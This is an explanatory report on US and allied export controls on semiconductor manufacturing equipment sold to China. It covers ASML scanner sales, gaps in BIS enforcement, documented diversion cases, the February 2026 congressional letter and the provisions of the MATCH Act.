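American firms could also sell to listed companies if BIS gave them a licence. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. BIS approved 110, denied 22 and returned 32 without a decision, and the other 32 were still pending. Another toolmaker obtained 39 approvals from 66 applications. The records did not identify the equipment, though the committee thought it very unlikely that BIS had approved advanced tools. BIS presumed denial under its 2020 policy for SMIC only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below.

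State-owned enterprises provided 69% of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024. The committee concluded that companies selling to China's chip industry would inevitably do business with organisations the party directly commands. The 69% figure is weak evidence of military use, because it does not distinguish state-owned factories that make chips for cars from those that make them for weapons.

### The claim that Dutch lithography sales doubled twice

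The members' letter, published by the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, stated that Dutch sales of advanced lithography equipment to China doubled from 2022 to 2023 and again from 2023 to 2024. The committee's report gives China's share of the machines ASML sold worldwide:

| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| DUV dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

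McGuire put China's purchases of immersion machines at 90 in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. By that count, China bought 4.5 to 6 times as many in 2024 as in 2022. Two doublings would have made sales four times as high, so the claim that they doubled twice holds over the two years as a whole.

It is less clear that sales doubled in each year. If China bought 90 machines in 2024, it could have bought no more than 45 in 2023 for sales to have doubled. China took 45% of ASML's immersion machines in 2023, so ASML would have had to sell no more than about 100 worldwide that year, compared with nearly 130 in 2024. The members also did not say whether they meant the number of machines or the money spent on them.

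Chinese chipmakers also shifted to less capable machines as they bought more of them. Their orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the more accurate NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero because of Dutch export restrictions.

China's share of ASML's revenue had fallen by the time the members sent their letter. It was 36% in 2024 and 24% in the first quarter of 2025. By the first half of 2026 it was about 16%, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. A falling share can partly reflect higher sales elsewhere, and Reuters reported that Chinese chipmakers were still buying large numbers of the less advanced DUV machines.

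### China's total tool imports

By one count, China's imports of chipmaking tools rose nearly fivefold, from $10.7 billion in 2016 to about $51.1 billion in 2025. 芯智讯's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速* (2026), a Chinese-language article, cites a lower figure from the industry association SEMI for China's entire equipment market in 2025, $49.31 billion. Imports should be smaller than that total, which includes tools from Chinese suppliers, so the import figure probably covers machinery or parts that SEMI leaves out.

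The same article cites an estimate by the research firm MIR that Chinese suppliers received 21% of the money spent on wafer-processing tools in China in 2025. If that share applied to the whole market, foreign suppliers would have received about $39 billion. This rough estimate is close to the committee's total for 2024.

China's equipment market barely changed in size between 2024 and 2025, but Chinese toolmakers took a larger share of it. They had received 10% of spending on wafer-processing tools in 2021. In etching, their share of spending rose from 10% in 2021 to 37% in 2025. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, measured their share of installed tools instead of spending and found that it rose from about 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025.

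Japanese suppliers have lost business as a result. Five large Japanese equipment companies, including Tokyo Electron, sold 12% less to China in the fiscal year ending March 2026, the first such fall. Lithography has changed much less. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026) found that Chinese toolmakers kept gaining market share in etching, deposition and several other fields in 2025, but that lithography remained one of their weakest.

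### Older chips, advanced chips and stockpiles

Sales records show who bought a scanner but not which chips it is used to make. Ball (2025) explained in *Export Control Loopholes* that an immersion scanner can make either older 28-nanometre chips or advanced 7-nanometre ones. The Dutch government allows sales of one such scanner, the NXT:1980i, to certain Chinese companies for making older chips.

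Much of the equipment probably went to factories that make mature chips (28 nanometres and older). McGuire put China's share of the world's mature-chip production at 34% in 2023 and cited a projection of 47% by 2027. Almost 60% of the mature-chip factories that began production worldwide between 2023 and 2025 were in China, and they would have needed a lot of equipment.

Advanced logic chips account for much less of China's output. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China's capacity to make them had grown only modestly since 2020. It cited a US government assessment that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, although another estimate put the figure as high as 800,000. But Ball testified that ASML immersion machines had made every one of Huawei's chips, so even a small proportion of the imported scanners could matter a great deal.

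The committee noted that the US thresholds for advanced memory cover most of the memory chips China produces. Tools sold to the memory makers YMTC and CXMT, both major customers of the foreign toolmakers, are therefore more likely to have gone into advanced-node production than tools sold to a typical Chinese logic factory.

The evidence for stockpiling comes mainly from the timing. Purchases of immersion scanners surged as export controls tightened, and ASML's share of revenue from China then fell, as it would if customers had bought machines before they needed them. But the backlog of old orders also contributed to the surge. Ball told Congress that machines sold for older chips are "either stockpiled or diverted" to advanced production. The committee said only that Chinese companies "could be" diverting them. Neither Ball nor the committee said how many machines were in storage or had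 been moved to advanced production lines.

### Upgraded scanners

Chinese factories that make advanced smartphone and AI chips have also upgraded their existing ASML immersion scanners, according to a Financial Times report cited in OODA Loop's *China boosts AI chip output by upgrading older ASML machines*. Fudzilla's account of the same report says the factories bought better lenses, sensors and wafer stages (the moving tables that position the wafer) on the secondary market. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* says independent engineers helped with the work.

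These parts improve overlay, so an upgraded NXT:1980i could reach the 1.50-nanometre threshold for US countrywide control. Members of Congress wrote that the upgrades "likely" exceed the export thresholds. Their claim is plausible, but the reporting relies on unnamed people familiar with the work, and the size of the improvement is uncertain.

If the reports are accurate, governments would have to restrict replacement parts and the specialists who fit them, as well as complete machines, to limit what Chinese factories can do with the equipment.

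### The hearing on subcomponents

On 20 November 2025 the House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on South and Central Asia heard from three witnesses, listed in the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Export Control Loopholes* (2025). Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation had helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations had worked on export controls at the White House and State Department. Kevin Wolf, a trade lawyer at Akin Gump, had been a Commerce Department official.

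McGuire explained why US restrictions on subcomponents had done less than intended. The United States had put most Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List, but its allies controlled only parts specially designed for tools under countrywide control. Toolmakers often design their machines to accept parts from competing suppliers. A Chinese company that could no longer buy an American vacuum pump, for example, might be able to fit a Japanese one instead.

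Ball added that US and allied companies could still sell China some subcomponents of EUV machines. Bill Huizenga, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, similarly complained in *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2025) that the United States and its allies were supplying the parts China needed to build its own tools.

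Later reporting supported lawmakers' concern about foreign parts. According to The Next Web's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*, the main machine in a Chinese DUV lithography project coordinated by Huawei still uses German lenses. In 2025 the Select Committee had reported that Chinese toolmakers lacked optics as good as Zeiss's and were trying less efficient alternatives.

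McGuire was also concerned about servicing. He said that allied companies still had staff at advanced Chinese factories, including those of SMIC and Huawei, and that China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help.

### Disagreements over what to do

The Select Committee made nine recommendations. The broadest was a countrywide control, with a presumption of denial, on all tools that can process 300-millimetre wafers and on other chokepoint equipment, including older immersion scanners. Factories also use 300-millimetre wafers for many older chips, so the control would extend far beyond advanced production. To avoid disrupting global supplies, the committee suggested that servicing could continue at existing factories that make older chips.

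Its other recommendations were to:

- persuade allies to match US controls, and use the Foreign Direct Product Rule if they refuse
- restrict more Chinese chipmakers and stop allied companies from supplying them
- prevent diversion through factory inspections and location tracking
- bar any factory that uses US or allied tools from also using Chinese ones
- control important subcomponents
- give BIS more money and staff
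- reward whistleblowers who report violations
- support American and allied toolmakers

McGuire endorsed all nine. He also wanted BIS to immediately suspend the exemption for the Netherlands, Japan and the other 31 countries, then restore it for each country that fully matched US controls. To restrict allied servicing, he proposed using an existing US rule against working on equipment that was exported or used illegally.

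Ball preferred to try diplomacy first, and to use the Foreign Direct Product Rule if diplomacy did not succeed soon. He questioned whether the United States should help China build a strong position in older chips, but left that decision to Congress. He also warned that controls the United States imposes alone can hurt American companies and help their foreign competitors.

Wolf was more cautious about new restrictions. He urged lawmakers to define the loopholes precisely and weigh the benefits of closing them against the harm to US industry, according to Citizen Portal's AI-generated summary, *Experts tell House panel export-control gaps let China build chipmaking capacity* (2025). Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025) reported that he also called for BIS to hire more technical specialists, Mandarin speakers and people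 with intelligence experience.

Members of both parties wanted tighter controls but blamed different administrations for the gaps. Huizenga said that President Biden had given allies a "free pass" to keep supplying China. Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, blamed President Trump. She argued that when he suspended the affiliates rule as part of a trade deal, he turned export controls into a bargaining chip and gave China an excuse to treat any new restriction as a return to the trade war (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *Ranking Member Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks at South and Central Asia Subcommittee*, 2025).

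## The letter of February 2026

Bill Huizenga and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, who had blamed different presidents at the November hearing, both signed the letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick. Four Republicans and four Democrats signed in all:

- Brian Mast (Republican), chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee
- Gregory Meeks (Democrat), the committee's ranking member, or senior Democrat
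- Bill Huizenga (Republican), chairman of its subcommittee on South and Central Asia
- Sydney Kamlager-Dove (Democrat), the subcommittee's ranking member
- John Moolenaar (Republican), chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party
- Representatives Michael Baumgartner (Republican), Greg Stanton (Democrat) and Johnny Olszewski (Democrat)

Rep. Gregory Meeks's office dates the letter 9 February and credits it to Meeks and Mast. Reuters' *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026) dates it 10 February and credits Moolenaar and Mast, with Meeks among the other signatories. The passages Reuters quotes match the text Meeks published, so both describe the same letter. The credits probably differ because the members' offices announced it separately.

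The letter had no legal force, but its signatories included the leaders of the House committee that handles export control bills. In April, Baumgartner introduced the MATCH Act in the House.

### The argument for countrywide controls

The members argued that chipmaking tools are among the strongest forms of leverage the United States has over China. They complained that some foreign-made chokepoint tools are restricted only when they are bound for named Chinese companies. Once a machine is in China, they wrote, US officials can do little to find out who is using it or for what. They concluded that entity-specific controls were valuable but could not replace countrywide ones for the most critical tools.

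There is good evidence that China depends on foreign tools. McGuire told Congress that equipment makes up 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced factory. He estimated that a factory using only Chinese tools could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2004.

The members overstated their case when they called each chokepoint tool that enters China "a permanent loss of American leverage." Later in the letter, they asked for limits on servicing because tools already in China need so much of it. If foreign governments can still stop a machine's maintenance, they have kept some leverage over its owner.

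The members' description of the gap fits US rules better than Dutch ones. The Netherlands already requires a licence to send the less accurate immersion scanners to any Chinese buyer, but it approves some applications. To satisfy the members, the Dutch government would mainly have to change how it decides those applications.

### What US officials can check in China

BIS checks a shipment by sending an export control officer to the buyer to confirm that the goods are there and being used as declared. The members wrote that such a visit needs advance permission from the Chinese authorities and can take weeks or months to arrange, and that Chinese security personnel escort the officer.

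Officers in China must also make the visit within 180 days of shipment, while in other countries they can generally check goods for up to five years, according to *House 90-Day Review Report*, the law firm Kelley Drye's summary of a 2023 congressional review. A factory in China could therefore use a machine as promised for six months, then use it for something else with little risk of an inspection.

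BIS enforcement official Kevin Kurland testified that before October 2022 the Chinese government had not permitted an end-use check for over two years, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). BIS then adopted a new policy for its Unverified List of firms whose compliance it has been unable to confirm. If a listed firm did not allow a check within 60 days, BIS could move it to the Entity List. The memory maker YMTC was among 31 Chinese organisations that BIS put on the Unverified List at the time, according to JD Supra's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy*. BIS completed more than 130 checks in China over the following year, so Beijing does respond to pressure on this point.

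BIS still checks very few shipments. The figures below come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) and cover all kinds of goods sent to China and Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year | Exports | Selected for a check after shipment | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 1 in 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 1 in 24,600 |
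| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 1 in 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 1 in 10,300 |

These ratios probably understate how often BIS checks chipmaking tools, because its staff choose shipments that look risky and most exports are harmless. The figures for 2020 to 2022 seem to conflict with Kurland's testimony, but officers may have made those checks in Hong Kong, or BIS may have selected shipments that nobody could visit.

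BIS was responsible for some of the failures. Of the 642 checks it selected over the five years, 99 were still open at the time of the audit, including 23 that officers had never carried out. BIS managers learned of the backlog only through the audit. In 13 cases, staff had not added a Chinese company to an internal watch list after a check with an unfavorable result. BIS accepted the inspector general's recommendations.

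The agency is also small. Its head, Kessler (2026), told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* that BIS's enforcement resources were "spread too thin." The agency had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas and was asking for money to increase that to 65.

Extra officers would help less with chipmaking tools than with most goods. An officer can confirm that a scanner is where it should be. But the same scanner can print 28-nanometre chips on the day of the visit and 7-nanometre chips a week later, and only production records or the wafers themselves would reveal the change.

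BIS has even less control over the foreign machines that most concerned the members, because its checks cover only goods under US jurisdiction. If ASML ships a scanner with little US content from the Netherlands, under a Dutch licence and the US exemption for allied suppliers, BIS has no US licence conditions to verify.

### Documented cases of diversion

In September 2025, BIS put two Chinese companies, GMC Semiconductor Technology and Jicun Semiconductor Technology, on the Entity List. It said they had illegally acquired American chipmaking equipment for SMIC and its Beijing affiliate (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Adds 32 to Entity List for Diverting Items to China, Russia*, 2025).

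In a smaller case, the Shanghai affiliate of Exyte, a German engineering company, arranged for Chinese suppliers to transfer 884 parts worth about $2.8 million to SMIC between March 2021 and March 2022. The parts were ordinary ones, including flowmeters and pressure transmitters, and none was on the Commerce Control List. The company had not realised that it needed a US licence for goods already in China. BIS learned of the transfers from Exyte itself and fined it $1.5 million in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Exyte $1.5 Million for Unlicensed Transfers to China’s SMIC* (2026).

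Sometimes a factory may not have to move the machine. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two SMIC factories joined by an overhead track that can carry wafers between them automatically. One made advanced chips and was on the Entity List, while the other could import many advanced tools because it supposedly made only older chips. The paper also describes a company linked to Huawei that was building a factory across the street from a listed chipmaker.

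Patel and colleagues concluded that governments should treat all Chinese factories as interchangeable and assume that nobody can control how a tool is used once it is in China. Their evidence shows that sharing would be easy, but not that any wafers crossed the bridge. Five weeks later, BIS took the possibility seriously enough to make such connections a formal warning sign.

None of these cases involves a lithography scanner that one Chinese factory bought and another used, although scanners are the tools for which the members most wanted countrywide controls. A scanner is harder to divert than a flowmeter, because moving it between cities means dismantling, transporting and recalibrating a machine with delicate optics, probably with specialist help.

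BIS announced the largest recent penalty on 12 February, three days after the date on the letter. Applied Materials would pay about $252 million for shipping ion implanters, which embed charged atoms in silicon, to a Chinese customer on the Entity List. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, the company sent the machines, worth about $126 million, to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China without applying for a licence. A countrywide control would not stop an exporter from breaking the law this way, but it would make the violation easier to spot.

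The main advantage of a countrywide control is that it moves enforcement to the point of export. Officials would check whether a handful of toolmakers were sending restricted machines to China, instead of having to work out which of many related Chinese companies would end up using them. McGuire made the same argument, calling such controls relatively easy to implement and much less open to diversion inside China.

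Countrywide controls would also block sales to factories that really do make only older chips. BIS relaxed some of its countrywide controls in December 2024 for that reason, a change the members did not address. If governments made exceptions, for example for Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China, they would again have to rely on promises about how the tools were used.

### What the members asked for

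The members wanted the administration to try diplomacy first and gave the main task to the State Department. They made five requests:

- Press allies to adopt countrywide controls on key chokepoint equipment and subcomponents.
- Set "clear and reasonable deadlines" for them to do so.
- Be ready to close the remaining gaps without them after that, including by barring US parts from chokepoint tools bound for China.
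- Work with allies to restrict the servicing of chokepoint equipment anywhere in China, "to the extent feasible."
- Brief the members within a month on the strategy and timetable for winning allied cooperation.

They proposed no dates for the deadlines.

Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States claims authority over the finished machine. A ban on American parts would instead restrict American suppliers, who could sell components to ASML only for scanners going to customers outside China. ASML would have to keep scanners bound for China separate from the rest and satisfy its suppliers that it had done so.

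According to McGuire, the advanced tools that ASML and Tokyo Electron sell depend on parts that only American companies make, so neither company could quickly switch to other suppliers. Over time, though, a ban would give both a reason to try, as American firms warned BIS in 2022.

McGuire had proposed restricting servicing at advanced factories, while the members wanted to restrict servicing of chokepoint equipment throughout China. Their qualification about feasibility suggests they expected this to be the hardest request for allies to accept. They did not mention the drawback that a full ban would send home service engineers, who are among the few foreigners who regularly see how a Chinese factory uses its machines.

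### "All equipment" that China cannot produce

Tom's Hardware's *U.S. lawmakers demand sales ban on chipmaking tools to China* described the request as a ban on "virtually all chipmaking tools" except those China can make itself. The exception is large because Chinese firms already sell many of the etching tools that factories in China buy, and under the members' definition foreign companies could keep selling the same kinds. The restrictions would mainly affect lithography, where Chinese toolmakers are weakest, and the most advanced tools of other kinds.

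One reason to draw the line there is commercial. If China can already make a tool, banning foreign companies from selling it there mostly shifts sales to the Chinese manufacturer. Patel and colleagues had recommended a similar division, in which Western companies could compete freely in the easier categories and the United States and its allies would jointly restrict the harder ones.

The definition is unclear, however. The members asked for controls on "key" chokepoint equipment but defined it as "all equipment and subcomponents that China cannot produce indigenously," which could be a much longer list. They did not say whether a Chinese tool had to match the foreign one in quality, or how many China had to be able to build. If one working machine were enough, SMEE's unproven immersion scanner could take all immersion scanners off the list, which the members plainly did not want.

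The list would also shrink as Chinese toolmakers improved. Each time one of them succeeded with a new product, governments would have to decide whether to let foreign competitors back into the market. The members did not say who would decide this or how often.

### The administration's position in early 2026

The Trump administration had endorsed part of what the members wanted. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for closing loopholes in the controls on chipmaking equipment, as McGuire noted. But by February the administration was relaxing its restrictions on AI chips and trying to preserve a trade truce with Beijing.

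On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a powerful AI chip made by Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect on 13 January, when it began reviewing applications to export the H200 and similar chips case by case. Applicants must show that the sales will not reduce the production capacity available to US customers, that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product, and that the Chinese buyer has compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers. The administration was therefore relying on Chinese companies' assurances about end use less than a month before the members warned that such assurances are hard to check. More advanced chips, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, remained under a presumption of denial, according to The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China’s chip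 equipment*.

Someone can support both policies, because a country that can buy American chips but not the tools to make its own remains dependent on American suppliers. Kessler said the H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem." Moolenaar's committee disagreed. In a December letter to Lutnick about the H200, the House Select Committee on China (2025) credited equipment controls with holding back SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, and pointed out that Huawei's next planned AI chip, the 910D, was less capable than the 910C. If tool controls are the reason China is short of good AI chips, selling it better ones would undo some of what the controls achieved.

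The truce made new export controls harder to adopt. The administration had already traded controls for concessions in July 2025, when BIS dropped licence requirements on chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for US firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In the week of the members' letter, Reuters reported that the administration had shelved several other measures before Trump's planned visit to Beijing in April, including a ban on China Telecom's US operations and restrictions on Chinese equipment for American data centres (*US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*, carried by The Standard).

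None of the shelved measures concerned chipmaking tools. But Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, told Reuters that she expected no new export controls before the visit. She said that China had made clear that it regarded an end to such controls as part of stabilising relations, and that its power to restrict rare earths "ties the president's hands." The Commerce Department replied that it was using its authority to deal with security risks from foreign technology.

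The truce may also have made checks inside China harder. By July 2026, BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List for eight months, according to Legis1, a political news service. The threat of being listed had persuaded China to let inspectors in after 2022, and that threat is weaker if BIS has stopped listing companies.

The members' one-month deadline for a briefing passed around 9 March. Neither department appears to have published a reply, and there is no public record of a briefing. Departments often brief members of Congress in private, so this does not prove that they ignored the request.

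The Commerce Department tightened tool controls in April, but only for particular factories. It ordered Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA to stop selling equipment to several sites owned by Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, according to *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026) from FDD, a Washington research institute. Reuters had reported in March that Hua Hong could now make 7-nanometre chips. The orders went to American companies, which already faced tighter restrictions than their Dutch and Japanese competitors. In written testimony to the Foreign Affairs Committee in July, Kessler listed the Applied Materials penalty among BIS's enforcement successes but did not mention allied controls on chipmaking tools.

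## The MATCH Act as introduced in April 2026

On 2 April 2026, about three weeks after the members' deadline for a briefing, Rep. Michael Baumgartner introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would turn most of their requests into law. The bill would give allied governments 150 days to match US controls on the most important chipmaking tools. If they did not, the United States would impose its own controls on their tools. Presidents Trump and Biden, rather than Congress, had led the earlier rounds of restrictions on Chinese chipmaking, as Sterling noted for Reuters.

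### From letter to bill

February's headlines about a ban on tool sales referred to the members' letter. Tom's Hardware wrote that lawmakers were demanding a "sales ban," but neither it nor Reuters mentioned a bill. Brian Mast told an industry event on 3 February that his committee would work to "codify" export controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026). Neither the bill he was sponsoring at the time, H.R. 6875, which dealt with AI chips, nor a November 2025 bill on chipmaking tools was an early form of the MATCH Act. The November bill would have restricted Chinese equipment imported into the United States, as DIGITIMES, a technology news outlet, explained.

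The earliest known text is a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) dated 27 March, more than six weeks after the letter. The draft matches in substance the bill Baumgartner introduced. The plan clearly comes from the letter, but the members had left the deadlines blank and the bill set them.

Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced H.R. 8170 with ten original co-sponsors, five from each party. Two of them, John Moolenaar and Bill Huizenga, had also signed the letter. None of the four Democrats who signed it was an original co-sponsor, and neither was Mast, whose Foreign Affairs Committee received the bill. The bill later reached 19 Republican and 9 Democratic co-sponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics bill tracker *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH)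 Act of 2026* (2026).

Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version, S. 4281, on 13 April. Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, joined them, and the bill went to the Banking Committee. Some accounts date both bills to 2 April because the senators issued press releases that day. *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Andy Kim, 2026) described the bill as already introduced, while *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) correctly described it as forthcoming.

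### The timetable

Both bills give the work to the Secretary of State and the head of BIS. All the deadlines run from enactment, the day the bill becomes law:

- Day 1: State and BIS begin negotiating with every allied supplier country.
- Day 60: They send Congress a list of the tools and factories that the law covers, and update it every year.
- Day 90: They brief Congress on the talks, on possible incentives and on which countries have not yet acted.
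- Day 150: The United States applies the new controls to American tools. State and BIS also report whether each ally has adopted matching controls.
- Day 240: This is the latest possible date for the report on allies if the agencies use their one waiver of up to 90 days.

If an ally has not acted by the deadline, the United States must write rules for tools exported from that country, but neither bill sets a date for those rules. The 150-day deadline applies to the controls on American tools and to the report on allies, so weeks or months could pass before a Dutch or Japanese company faced a new US restriction.

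An allied supplier country is any country that produces covered equipment and is outside the restricted group. The sponsors mainly had the Netherlands and Japan in mind. Germany would probably qualify too, because covered equipment includes components and Zeiss makes lenses for lithography machines there.

Each ally would have to refuse licences for sending covered tools anywhere in China, and for supplying or servicing almost any item at covered factories. Measures with "the same practical effect" would also count. The Dutch government could largely meet the requirement on immersion scanners by rejecting applications under its existing licensing rule. The requirement on factories would be harder to meet, because Dutch controls apply to listed types of equipment and a covered factory buys many things that are not listed.

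The bills require allies to put the controls into effect within 150 days. Progress toward that only makes them eligible for the waiver. The sponsors make the deadline sound more lenient in their press releases, where they say the US will act if allies "cannot demonstrate progress" within 150 days. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) repeats this description.

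To grant the waiver, State and BIS would need the agreement of the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. They would have to certify that the delay served national security and that allies were taking "concrete, verifiable steps." They would also have to tell Congress what they had done to prevent stockpiling, since Chinese companies could use the extra time to buy more machines.

If an ally later adopted matching controls, the United States could lift its own controls on that country's exports. If the agencies then found that the ally had materially weakened its rules, they would have 60 days to restore the US controls.

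### How US law would cover a foreign machine

US controls can already apply to foreign-made tools, but BIS exempts most shipments from the Netherlands, Japan and 31 other countries from the relevant rules. The MATCH Act would require the United States to override that exemption for any ally that missed the deadline.

The bills rely on a broad definition of an "applicable item," which is anything that is, or could be made, subject to the Export Administration Regulations. Besides American goods, this includes foreign-made items that meet any of these conditions:

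- The item is the direct product of US technology or software, or of a plant that is.
- The item contains more than zero per cent US content.
- The item contains a chip that was "presumptively" designed or made, directly or indirectly, with US technology, software or equipment.

With the threshold for US content at zero, a single controlled American sensor worth $600 would bring a $60 million Dutch scanner under US law. The House bill counts only "controlled" US content, but the Senate bill omits that word, so even an ordinary American screw might count.

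ASML could in theory escape the zero threshold by replacing every American part, but the clause on embedded chips would still apply to almost any modern scanner. The word "presumptively" also puts the burden of proof on the seller, so ASML would have to show that none of the chips had such a connection. That might mean tracing the production history of a cheap power controller on a circuit board bought from a subcontractor.

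BIS already uses a similar test for chips, but it affects sales of a scanner like the NXT:1980i only for certain buyers and factories. The MATCH Act would extend US jurisdiction to sales to any Chinese buyer.

The definition sets how far BIS's new rules may extend, but does not by itself require anyone to obtain a licence. BIS could claim jurisdiction over the finished machine, forbid American suppliers to provide essential components for machines going to China, as the members had suggested in February, or do both. Restricting components would offend the Dutch government less, since BIS would be giving orders to American companies, but ASML would lose the sale either way.

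### Which tools the bills cover

The bills set a test for the quality and quantity of Chinese tools, both of which the letter had left vague. A tool is covered unless a country of concern makes it in volume and with capabilities comparable to the global market leader's. Foreign companies can't sell a tool freely until China meets both conditions.

The House bill leaves "high volume" undefined. Under the Senate bill, Chinese producers must be able to meet 75% of current demand from all countries of concern. A Chinese tool meets the Senate bill's quality test if advanced chipmakers based elsewhere would be at least as willing to use it in volume production, considering cost, speed, reliability and precision.

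Few Chinese tools would pass the Senate bill's 75% test. Even in etching, one of China's strongest fields, MIR estimates that domestic suppliers received only 37% of spending in 2025. That figure measures sales rather than capacity, and some kinds of etcher may do better than the average, but it is far below 75%. Neither bill names dry lithography scanners, but they might also count as chokepoint equipment because China makes so few lithography machines of its own. A literal reading of the Senate test could therefore produce a much wider ban than the one on immersion scanners that the sponsors emphasised.

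State and BIS would apply the test to most equipment, but some tools are on the list from the start:

- All tools, materials and software that already need a US licence for every destination in China. These include EUV machines.
- All DUV immersion scanners, cryogenic etching tools and cobalt deposition tools.
- Tools that etch or fill through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that run through stacked chips.
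- Tools and components in category 3B993, unless the agencies find that China can make them. The House bill also puts 3B001 and 3B002 in this group.

The House bill covers the named types "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics." The Senate bill simply covers all of them. Under either wording, the controls would no longer depend on small differences in overlay, and they would also cover older immersion scanners that are too inaccurate to fall under either 3B001 or 3B993.

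The sponsors deliberately included tools for making older chips. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, 2026) argued that Chinese-made older chips were now common in American weapons systems and critical infrastructure. This concern is separate from AI, and it supports a ban on selling tools even to factories that don't plan to make advanced chips. The risk of diversion supports banning those sales only because officials cannot tell which factories those are.

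The bills also fix the comparison with China as of the date of enactment. If SMEE began mass-producing a good immersion scanner two years later, ASML would still be unable to sell a competing model in China. This keeps the list from shrinking whenever a Chinese company announces a new product, but it could bar foreign toolmakers from a market that Chinese competitors already supply.

By 16 April, the sponsors had circulated a narrower draft that dropped the blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools but kept the one on immersion scanners, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) and Tom's Hardware.

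### Which factories the bills cover

The restrictions on covered factories would extend beyond chokepoint tools to every applicable item, so a German company might be unable to sell SMIC an ordinary flowmeter if it contained a chip. Both bills impose a licensing policy of denial, not the presumption of denial that Tom's Hardware described, so officials would have no discretion to approve a deserving case.

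The bills also restrict servicing, which they define to include staff training and sharing "industry best practices for maintenance." Under this definition, an engineer in Veldhoven who advised a SMIC technician by phone would be providing a service.

A factory can be covered because of what it makes or who owns it. Both bills cover factories that make advanced-node chips, with some exceptions for foreign owners. The bills use BIS's own definition of advanced-node chips, so BIS could keep the threshold up to date, but it could also loosen the threshold so that some factories would no longer be covered.

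The bills apply to five Chinese companies, either by name or by reference to an earlier law: SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, Huawei, and Hua Hong. They cover all of these companies' factories, including those that make only older chips. The defence act for 2023 had already barred federal agencies from buying chips from SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, and the MATCH Act's operative clauses refer to that law instead of listing the three again.

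Both bills also cover Chinese toolmakers. The House bill names ten of them, including SMEE, NAURA and AMEC, in an introductory statement that has no legal force. The Senate bill omits those names, but the binding parts of both bills cover every maker of chipmaking equipment based in a country of concern. This would address the gap in allied controls on parts that McGuire had described in November. For example, a Japanese company could no longer sell an ordinary vacuum pump to NAURA if the pump contained American parts or a chip made with American technology.

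The MATCH Act's rules on related companies are stricter than BIS's affiliates rule because they set no minimum shareholding. They cover subsidiaries, affiliates and successors of the named companies and of Chinese toolmakers, and any company that has a joint venture, joint research agreement or technology transfer agreement with them. Read literally, the bill could cover a European chipmaker's factories in Europe if the chipmaker had developed a product with Hua Hong. The sponsors probably did not intend this, and their press releases mention only subsidiaries and affiliates.

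The House bill also covers any factory that one of these companies has ever owned, so SMIC could not free a plant from the restrictions by selling it. It also covers factories "manufacturing at the direction of" one of them, so a chipmaker with no ownership ties to Huawei would be covered if it took production orders from Huawei. The House clause on business partners refers to the wrong paragraph of the bill, an error the Senate version corrects.

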